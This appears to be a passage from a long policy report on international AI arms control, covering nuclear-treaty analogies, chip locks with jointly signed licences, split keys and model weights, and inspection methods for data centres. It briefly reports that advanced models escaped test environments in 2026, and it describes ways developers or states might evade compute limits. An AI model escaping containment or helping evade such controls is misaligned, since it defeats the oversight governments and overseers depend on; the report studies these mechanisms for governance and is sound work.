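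**Copying.** To give another country a nuclear programme, a state has to move reactors, fuel and scientists, which intelligence agencies are likely to notice. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with an openly released AI model, which very little can stop from spreading. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

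Encryption software, one of RAND's four historical comparisons with AI, may be a closer parallel. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for years but largely dropped the restrictions in 2000, when such software was already widely available abroad.

Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Even after learning how to build a bomb, the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. A stolen AI model, by contrast, is already the finished product, although running millions of copies would still take a great many chips.

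Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, so a government that signs an AI treaty is promising the good behaviour of firms it doesn't own. International agreements already cover some commercial activity. IAEA inspectors visit commercial nuclear plants, and Baker finds that protecting commercial secrets and national industries was already a concern in nuclear negotiations. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI.

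Private ownership changes the politics of arms control. The Pentagon had reasons to oppose particular limits on missiles, but it could not raise money from investors by promising to exceed them. AI companies have customers and shareholders who expect better models every year, and they can release a model before any government has decided whether it should be legal.

**Civilian value.** Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military uses. Countries can run ordinary power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly fifty countries meant to prevent both. AI has no such line, since the model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI is also useful to far more people. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per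 cent of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost every sector.

A treaty could limit the size of training runs, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, so that no one has to judge what a model is for. But this would also block useful models, which led Goldstein and Salib to reject arms control as a template. Civilian benefits can also encourage states to join an agreement. The NPT gave states a reason to accept inspection by offering them reactors and know-how. "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz describes, would offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that regulate it, and jointly restrict essential inputs for those outside the group. This could attract smaller countries but would do less to persuade China, which can build its own frontier models.

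The SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, and START took nine years from the first talks to signature, while AI models change substantially within months. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Nuclear weapons changed much more slowly than AI does, yet warheads still multiplied under SALT because the technology was moving faster than the treaty. An AI treaty would therefore need a quick way to revise its limits, and giving each government a veto would obstruct this.

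Panda recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Scientists developed much of the equipment for detecting nuclear tests years before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban. Baker counts about 300 stations in today's monitoring network, which detects acoustic waves and samples the air for particles.

Nuclear weapons have a clear threshold that AI lacks. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. The lack of a clear threshold is a serious problem for an AI version of the NPT, which would need a way to determine which states had crossed it. It matters less for an agreement like SALT, because negotiators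 can agree on an arbitrary limit, whether 1,000 launchers or 10²⁴ FLOP.

An arms control agreement needs a number that both sides can check, and dangerous AI capability has no such number. The neutron detector made a simple physical measurement that experts from either country could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are still too immature to convince all experts. FLOP are easier to measure, but a FLOP count, like a launcher count under SALT, is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

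When rivals negotiated nuclear arms control, everyone had seen what nuclear weapons could do. AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Companies disclosed in 2026 that advanced models had escaped from test environments, but the September Foreign Affairs essay expresses doubt that such incidents will produce lasting political pressure, because they did little large-scale damage and are far from most people's lives.

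The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan followed within a year and failed, and the NPT came twenty-three years after the bombings, when the superpowers feared a wave of new nuclear states. Zaidi and Dafoe do find that the bomb led to serious consideration, between 1944 and 1951, of proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might also briefly make radical proposals acceptable. Governments would still have to agree on who had caused it and whose AI to restrain, and if they blamed each other, the disaster could make agreement harder.

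### Which lessons survive the differences

Hatz thinks critics ask too much of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Scholars use nuclear history to describe strategic problems and to learn from failed policies, and AI doesn't have to closely resemble a bomb for either use. Nuclear history can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the study behind the Baruch Plan, has done this for researchers who now want international control of AI, though that doesn't show such control would work.

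Fujimoto and Benz, writing about military AI, give three reasons for relying mainly on nuclear precedents: the danger is on a similar scale, the record of verified agreements between hostile superpowers is the longest available, and AI researchers already know the basic concepts of deterrence. The long record is the best reason, since familiarity makes a comparison easier to explain but no more accurate. They also concede that current arms control is not ready for frontier AI and that it may be too early for formal limits, but they see a use for confidence-building measures in the meantime.

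Several critics would rather limit behaviour than technology. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet ships stopped manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. Because the agreement restricted only how captains behaved, it did not become obsolete when the ships improved. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China promise to restrict the use of AI in influence operations and to notify each other before large training runs. Horowitz and Kahn prefer technical standards of the kind that international bodies set for aviation and telecommunications. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

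These measures would be much easier to agree on than joint control, and they suit dangers that come from how people use AI. They would do less to prevent harm from a misaligned system. If misalignment is the main danger, states need to limit what developers build, and they must then face the problem of verifying that developers comply.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about that problem, at least for training that needs thousands of specialized chips. If engineers can find affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing secrets, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases, so states should be able to declare their data centres. By a rough calculation, inspecting only large data centres would cost about as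 much as nuclear safeguards, or less. This assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to evade the rules. It also assumes that governments care enough about AI to accept the expense, which Baker doubted in 2023.

Baker advises governments to start with a limited system and strengthen it later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspectors into their long-range missile bases. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. But policymakers greatly strengthened the agency's powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Iraq had not yet finished one, so they still had time to learn from the failure. If a secret AI project could reach superintelligence before anyone noticed it, there might be no chance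 to improve the inspections then.

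## Engineering: locks on chips and keys split between states

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires two inspectors to sign before a medium-sized training run can start, but a company's chips would still work if it went ahead without the signatures. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that work only with digital permission from both governments.

The shared start switch that Sastry and colleagues sketched in 2024 relies on digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a matching public key. To protect trade secrets, the developer might give the signers a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim about the run is true without revealing anything else.

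Sastry and colleagues left out most of the engineering. A training run is spread over thousands of chips, each doing ordinary arithmetic, so no one can tell the size of the run from a single chip. The owner also has physical possession of the chips and may have good reason to remove the lock. Two designs published in 2025 address these problems.

### A second processor that keeps count

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that puts a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip and seals both in a protective enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can monitor the work and stop it. It can also issue a signed certificate that the owner has followed a rule, without revealing the owner's code or data.

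Suppose the two governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches the count to any data the chip sends out. The receiving chip's processor records the count in a log that has a separate entry for every chip, because a single running total would count some work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000, but adding the incoming total to the first chip's own 2,000 would give 5,000. For a million chips the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange. When the entries add up to the limit, the processors halt the run.

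A developer could try to get around this by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in as fresh data. The design therefore delays outside data unless an auditor has vouched for it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps, but would need at least thirty months.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit regularly and only want to know what the chips did in the past. But a government that has decided to leave an agreement openly will not mind a broken seal, so a lock on future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip when its sensors detect a break-in.

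The guarantee processor installs an update to the rules only if the update has a set minimum number of valid signatures. It checks each signature against a list of authorized signers and ignores duplicates. For a two-key lock between two states, the list has two signers and the minimum is two. An update can also change the list, so a third state could join without anyone replacing the chips.

In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who helped develop the design, wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. He also wants the signers to be able to give up certain powers permanently, through an update that limits all later updates. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write such limits precisely enough. A promise that future rules will not disadvantage a particular state is easy to make but very hard to express in code.

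They also suggest a way to catch a state that approves stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Each state's signing key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that signing two conflicting updates would leave a trace. How this would work in detail is still a research question.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

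Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a simpler lock that controls whether a chip may run at all. It would build thousands of tiny "security blocks" into every AI chip, each controlling a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
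2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to a licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs that number and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits, and adds to the allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block shuts down its part of the chip.

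Each licence fits only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Petrie puts the chance of a new number matching an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵.

The large number of blocks protects the lock. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in most computer security a single successful attack is enough. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

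These licences do not distinguish a dangerous training run from a translation service. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks. Until then, a government that withheld its signature would stop everything on the chip.

Each government would have to program computers to sign the licences automatically, because there would be too many for officials to examine one by one. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each government's real decision would be when to make its computers stop signing. Those computers would be an obvious target for hackers.

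### How two governments can share one key

Petrie's paper leaves open who would control the licensing key. For joint control, neither government should be able to sign alone.

Cryptographers split a secret key so that each part is useless without the other. Simply giving each state half the digits would be a poor solution, because a state that held half of an eight-digit code would have only 10,000 possibilities left to try, instead of 100 million. Suppose that one digit of the code is 7. A computer picks a random digit, say 4, and gives it to Washington. Beijing gets 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. If a sum goes above 9, only its last digit counts. Beijing can't learn anything about the secret digit from its 3, because all ten digits remain equally likely. The secret would be 8 if Washington held a 5, for example, or 2 if Washington held a 9. The same method works for every digit of a long key.

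When two governments split a secret key, somebody has to put the parts together to use it, and whoever does so can keep a copy of the whole key. Joint signing avoids this weakness because the governments combine only their signatures.

In one common type of digital signature, the signer multiplies the secret key by a number derived from the message and adds a fresh random number to hide the key. Suppose Washington's share of the key is 3 and Beijing's is 5, so the whole key is 8, and the number derived from the message is 4.

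- Washington picks the random number 10 and sends 10 + 4 × 3 = 22.
- Beijing picks the random number 6 and sends 6 + 4 × 5 = 26.
- The sum is 48, which is also 16 + 4 × 8, the signature that a single holder of the whole key would produce with the random number 16.

The chip needs only the sum and the public key to check the signature. The two governments can create the public key in the same way, each contributing a public number derived from its own share, so the 8 never exists in one place. Real keys have about 77 digits, and real protocols add steps to stop either side from choosing its numbers dishonestly. Petrie's main design uses a type of signature called ECDSA, whose formula is harder to divide between two signers. Joint signing is still possible, but it requires more calculation and more messages.

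A chip could instead carry two public keys and require two separate signatures. This is simpler and shows who signed, but if the keys are wired into the circuits, the chip will always need those two signers. With a joint key, the governments can change their shares without touching the chips. If Washington's share goes from 3 to 1 and Beijing's from 5 to 7, the total is still 8, but a thief who stole Washington's old share can't combine it with Beijing's new one to get 8.

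Splitting a key protects the two governments from outsiders better than from each other. An outsider has to steal both shares, but Beijing already has one and needs to steal only Washington's. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft would not unlock them all.

### Letting a licence lapse

If the chips need licences that expire and that both governments must sign, either government can shut them down by refusing to sign the next one. Suppose each licence lasts three days and a model in an American data centre starts to behave alarmingly. If Beijing stops signing, the chips shut down within three days, even if Washington does not share its concern. Requiring Beijing's signature on American chips therefore restrains Washington. Requiring Washington's signature as well mainly guards against thieves, smugglers and companies that defy the American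 government.

Either government can also stop its rival with a kill switch of the sort that Plan A relies on, but the default is the opposite:

| | Licence that needs both signatures | Kill switch the rival can use alone |
|---|---|---|
| **If nobody acts** | The chips stop | The chips keep running |
| **How a worried government stops them** | It withholds its signature | It sends a command or attacks |
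| **Speed** | When the current licence runs out | At once, if the switch works |
| **If communications fail** | The chips eventually stop | The chips keep running, and a remote command may not arrive |
| **Hidden chips that have the mechanism** | They stop | The rival has to reach them first |
| **Starting again** | Both governments sign | After an attack, the owner needs new chips |

Petrie chose expiring licences because an "off" signal might not reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

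A kill switch can also be electronic. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways for a chip to destroy itself when someone breaks into its enclosure, including a voltage surge and a tiny reactive charge on its surface. Engineers could presumably make the same parts respond to a signed order from the rival, which would then not need missiles. But a forged or mistaken order would permanently destroy the data centre, whereas the governments can correct a mistaken refusal of a licence by issuing a new one.

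An owner could get around expiry because Petrie's blocks measure their allowance in operations, not days. The owner could leave chips switched on but idle, save up permission, and use it after the rival had stopped signing. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports on how much the chips have been used. Another solution would be a clock inside the chip, provided the owner could not tamper with it.

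### Splitting the model itself

The two states could also divide a model's weights, so that neither had a working copy. The simplest way is to encrypt the file and split the key, but the weights must be decrypted to run the model, and they can then be read on any machine that runs it unless the chips are built to prevent this.

Each state could instead hold half of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes its input. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and the computation for each would have to pass through both countries. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between data centres 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least a tenth of a second. That limits each answer to ten words or parts of words a second, however fast the chips are. Total output would fall less, because the data centres could work on many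 answers at once. Each state might also be able to train a replacement for the half it doesn't hold.

A more thorough method splits every weight, as with the digits of the key. Suppose a weight is 6. Washington holds 9 and Beijing holds −3. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, Washington computes 45 and Beijing computes −15, which add up to the correct answer, 30. But a model also performs steps that neither side can do on its own share, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and for those the two sides have to exchange messages. If a model had 100 layers and each needed just one round trip of a tenth of a second, a single piece of text would take ten seconds and a 500-piece answer nearly an hour and a half. Real protocols usually need several exchanges per layer. Putting both computers in one building would remove most of the delay, but whoever seized the building would get the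 whole model.

Splitting the weights also doesn't secure copies made earlier. If an American company trained the model, China would have to trust that the company had kept no copy, or the two states would have to train the model in split form from the start. Training takes far more computation than producing a single answer, so the delays would be much longer.

Davidad suggests keeping the weights whole but encrypted inside locked chips. The lock could keep a new model unusable until its developer had shared it with every party to the agreement. Each state could then run the model on its own chips but not retrain it, and the state that supplied it could not take it back. This would be far faster than computing on split weights, but its security would depend entirely on the enclosure protecting the chips.

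### What engineers had built by 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted twenty mechanisms by how close they were to use. Off-switches, licences enforced by the chip, on-chip FLOP counters, and Petrie and Aarne's flexible guarantees still required research and development. The mechanisms that were ready mostly helped governments monitor chips or enforce rules through paperwork.

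Some of the parts exist. By April 2025, a prototype guarantee processor could measure a chip's power use, which gives some indication of what the chip is doing. Nvidia had released an early version of a feature that protects the data and code on its chips and helps show what software they ran. That version covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on trustworthy records of how a developer had trained a model.

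IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest rating under an American government standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current ones, though someone broke an older IBM device. These enclosures protect small security processors, while an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which a sealed enclosure would have to let out. Davidad considers software more tractable, citing a Pentagon research project of the 2010s as proof that programmers can write it without exploitable bugs. He thinks it less clear that engineers can secure hardware against physical attack.

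The costs are designers' estimates, since nobody has run these locks at scale:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra cost that AI developers might accept | 1–2% normally, 5% under regulation, 20% with strong political backing |
| Encrypting the fast links between chips | About 3% of computing power |
| Encrypting traffic to the chip's main memory | About 11% of computing power |
| Developing a working system of flexible guarantees | $10 million to $100 million |
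| Building it into new chips and displacing older ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Time is the serious problem, since the cost is trivial by the standards of the AI industry. Petrie and Aarne hoped to have their system ready by 2027, in time for the wave of data-centre construction. Their estimate implies that if a leading manufacturer had begun work in October 2026, locked chips would dominate frontier AI between mid-2030 and late 2034.

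Measures that could be ready sooner offer weaker protection. Engineers could replace the network card through which a server's chips communicate, since data-centre operators already swap these cards for their own. Manufacturers could also change the built-in software of existing chips so that the chips need periodic authorization, and the authority could require evidence that the owner had kept the rules before each renewal. That might be possible fairly soon, but the lock would be only as strong as the security already on the chip.

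*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes from these long lead times that the tools should be developed now, before governments have decided whether to use them. The report came out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, who left tamper resistance against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

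### Old chips and suspect manufacturers

The millions of chips already sold would have none of these locks. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register the powerful ones and track them until they are obsolete. Locked chips could also release advanced models only to chips that prove they have an up-to-date lock. That would keep new models off old hardware, but a state could still use that hardware to train its own model.

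Governments would also have to decide which new chips need a lock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only specialized AI chips. It leaves to others the question of whether a state could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

Licences do help with chips that go missing. A state might report a shipment as lost when it had really gone to a secret data centre. If the chips needed fresh licences, the other government could refuse to sign for that shipment, whereas an inspector who only counted chips would still have to find them.

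Beijing might also suspect that an American-designed lock contained a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend open designs in which engineers from both sides must justify every choice. Petrie also proposes that inspectors take random chips apart and compare them with the published design.

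If that were not enough, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every chip would carry both and lock down if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would then be useless without the same weakness in the other. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. But either bloc could rig its processor to disagree on command, giving it a hidden off-switch for every chip in the world. Davidad's requirements explicitly rule out this kind of secret control. Aarne and Petrie mention using three processors and following the majority, but two rivals would have to find someone they both trusted to make the third.

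The enclosure is easier to divide. American and Chinese engineers could each build the boxes around the other country's chips, which would give each side a strong reason to make its boxes hard to open. Aarne and Petrie warn against dividing the guarantee processor this way, because a flaw in its licensing system could let the maker restrict the other side's chips.

### A state that owns the hardware

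The designers do not claim that their locks would defeat a determined government. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret, non-state project that has about a billion dollars. He treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious threat. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

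A frontier training run needs thousands of chips. If experts had to unlock each one by hand, a state would need a large and conspicuous operation to unlock enough of them, and foreign intelligence agencies would have time to notice. But a single flaw in the lock's software might unlock them all at once. To reduce that danger, Petrie would put several kinds of security block in every chip, based on different mathematics and including some that use no cryptography.

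A state could also make chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but note that it would take time and that no country had the whole supply chain for frontier chips when they wrote in 2025. Against a state, then, the locks mainly delay a breakout, which is useful only if the other government notices in time and is willing to act.

### The fear of being switched off

Making the lock harder for the chip's owner to remove also strengthens a rival state's threat to shut down the civilian economy by withholding its signature.

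One way to limit this danger is to choose how long each licence lasts. Long licences give a threatened country time to negotiate or prepare, but also let a runaway system operate for longer. Ten-minute licences would stop such a system almost at once, but a brief cable fault would have the same effect as an attack. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links as a backup. If those failed too, couriers could carry the licences on storage devices.

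Losing a key would be worse than losing a connection, because if a war or an accident destroyed one government's share of the key, no one could issue another licence and every chip would eventually stop. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that a spy could steal.

Aarne and Petrie propose that chips whose approvals have lapsed should fall back to a basic level of service that no government could revoke. They say in their technical report that this level would be hard to choose. If it were too high, a developer could continue dangerous work after its rival had refused consent, and if it were too low, civilian users would have almost no protection. Because governments would not control the fallback, they also could not force owners to repair it, so a security flaw might remain for as long as the chips were in use.

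## Verification estimates: what inspectors could count and what they would miss

Locked chips may not dominate frontier AI until the 2030s. An agreement signed before then would depend on people and instruments to monitor ordinary chips. *How to Catch a GPU* divides this work into three tasks: tracking every new chip to a monitored site, checking that monitored chips are used within the rules, and finding hidden chips. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as limits on AI became stricter.

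### How large a run inspectors must prevent

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring for those above 10²², and prohibits anyone from having more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. Among the looser proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, one bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two ban it above 10²⁷, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

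The limit determines how small a hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find. A training run takes this long:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a cheat gets 40 per cent of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
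|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 23 hours | 96 days |

Sixteen chips would need five years to complete a training run that the treaty bans, which helps to explain why it can exempt such small clusters. But a thousand hidden chips could complete one within a month. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could miss ten times as many chips before a banned run became possible in that time. The looser limit would be much easier to verify, but it would also permit far more capable models.

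A compute limit would become harder to verify over time. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, governments will have to lower the limit a thousandfold in a little over six years to hold capability constant, and inspectors will have to find clusters a thousandth of the size. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that Plan A has the same problem, and argues that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

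### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. Every frontier chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC does most of that work. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Inspectors could compare deliveries of memory with the number of finished chips, and a gap would suggest that someone was making undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* judges a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If the operator of a known factory refused inspection, the parties could halt its production.

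Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. American rules already require exporters to trace their customers down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on resellers. The Decoder reports a Bloomberg investigation of 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai that expected to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 70 per cent of the planned capacity was to be in a single complex near the Gobi Desert. The project documents did not explain how the owners would get the chips. These plans do not prove that anyone has the chips, but they do show that large projects leave paperwork that even journalists can find.

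Under Plan A, both governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the factories. The two states would then look for the chips already in use. Astral Codex Ten says that most of these are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and that the states could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips in this way.

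No government has tried such a count. The closest attempt is by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry from public sources. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Epoch located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

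A million chips is about 5 per cent of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A expects to miss. That doesn't refute the plan's estimate, because Epoch looked only for large, visible facilities, and a chip with an unknown owner is not necessarily hidden. Governments could demand sales records and enter buildings, though not equally well everywhere. Washington can obtain Nvidia's records far more easily than Huawei's, so it would depend heavily on what Chinese companies chose to show its auditors about chips designed and made in China.

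Plan A would move declared chips to licensed data centres, which it calls whitesites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how two states could guard such a site together. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a few gates that both sides watch, an arrangement with a precedent in the START treaty. Cameras inside would show whether anyone was removing, adding or altering chips. Data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and according to the paper this should be feasible in less than two years. Gathering the chips also provides a crude last resort, because the operator can cut a building's power from a single point if inspectors cannot tell what its chips are doing.

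### Telling training from use

Both plans let companies keep running approved models, so inspectors must be able to tell whether a data centre is running models for customers or training a new one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between these two uses among the things states could verify now or soon.

One method relies on the difference in how much chips communicate when training a model and when answering questions. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights. A model answering questions mainly receives and sends text. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, and inspectors limit every rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second. Sending one complete set of corrections would then take about 28 hours, whereas training normally needs a new set every few seconds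 or minutes. The limit would hardly affect question answering, because text takes up so little data.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. Inspectors would need to measure only the amount of traffic, not its contents. A cheat would compress the corrections that chips exchange during training and send them less often. Researchers already develop such methods for legitimate purposes, such as training one model across several sites, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists them among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce.

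Network taps, which copy the data passing through a data centre's cables, would reveal more. If the owner says that certain answers came from an approved model, inspectors can give the same questions to the same model on a separate machine and see whether the answers match. A small sample is enough. If inspectors check one record in a thousand at random, an owner who has falsified 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who has falsified 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Disguising a large training run as ordinary use would probably require falsifying far more records than that.

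Engineers have built parts of this system on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, whereas a real data centre has hundreds or thousands of racks. The company is also working on ways to wipe a machine's memory, which would stop an owner from slowly building up a new model there. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether splitting the light in an optical cable would weaken the signal too much, and whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps in time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology could be ready in one to two years. The blog's author has recommended grants to organizations developing it, so he knows the field but is not a detached observer.

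### Inspectors and spies

An inspector who can read everything that passes through a data centre can also steal it. The traffic includes customers' questions and documents, and may reveal how the company's models work. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, prepared for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) explains that China might want such information more than before because leading models are beginning to give a tactical advantage, particularly in cybersecurity. When he testified in April, outsiders could not try Anthropic's model Mythos, so Beijing would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities that would be valuable to any hacker.

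An inspection system would admit inspectors from the state most likely to steal from the facility. Even an honest inspector would learn where the chips were and how they were powered, which a military planner could use to choose targets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for inspectors to hold a cluster's owner to account without receiving the data. It uses a hash, a short number calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Taps on every cable between the chips and the outside world would hash all the traffic, and the inspectors would keep the hashes while the owner kept the data.

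Weeks later, the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and demand the matching data. The owner could not substitute an innocent file, because its hash would be different. The data would go into a sealed facility that repeats the computation and reports only what both sides have agreed to, such as whether the result came from an approved model. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would keep this facility disconnected from any outside network.

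The owner has to trust that the sealed facility will not leak information, and the inspector has to trust that it will report results accurately. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither side has to accept the other's processors. Each can repeat the calculation inside the facility on hardware it chooses and compare the results, and the only parts both must trust are simple analogue components that engineers can examine. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility.

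These safeguards protect the network traffic better than they protect the building, because someone still has to go inside to install the taps and make sure that no cable bypasses them. The system's security also depends on components that nobody has yet tested against a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that near-term research and policy changes could reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries about it. If governments put off this work until they want an agreement, their own security services might reject the only inspections available.

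### The search for undeclared sites

Inspectors can use hashes and cameras to check only declared chips. To find undeclared ones, a government would probably start with satellites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need several cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for a building of that size. Only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower.

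Clusters quickly become hard to recognize as they get smaller. A thousand H100s can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

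Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in America, some much larger than 10 megawatts. A foreign inspector would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and the state suspected of cheating could tell the utility what to hand over.

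All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s underground or inside a working factory, although it considers the larger figure difficult to conceal. Its lower limit of detection comes from a single study that used public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they do not publish how small.

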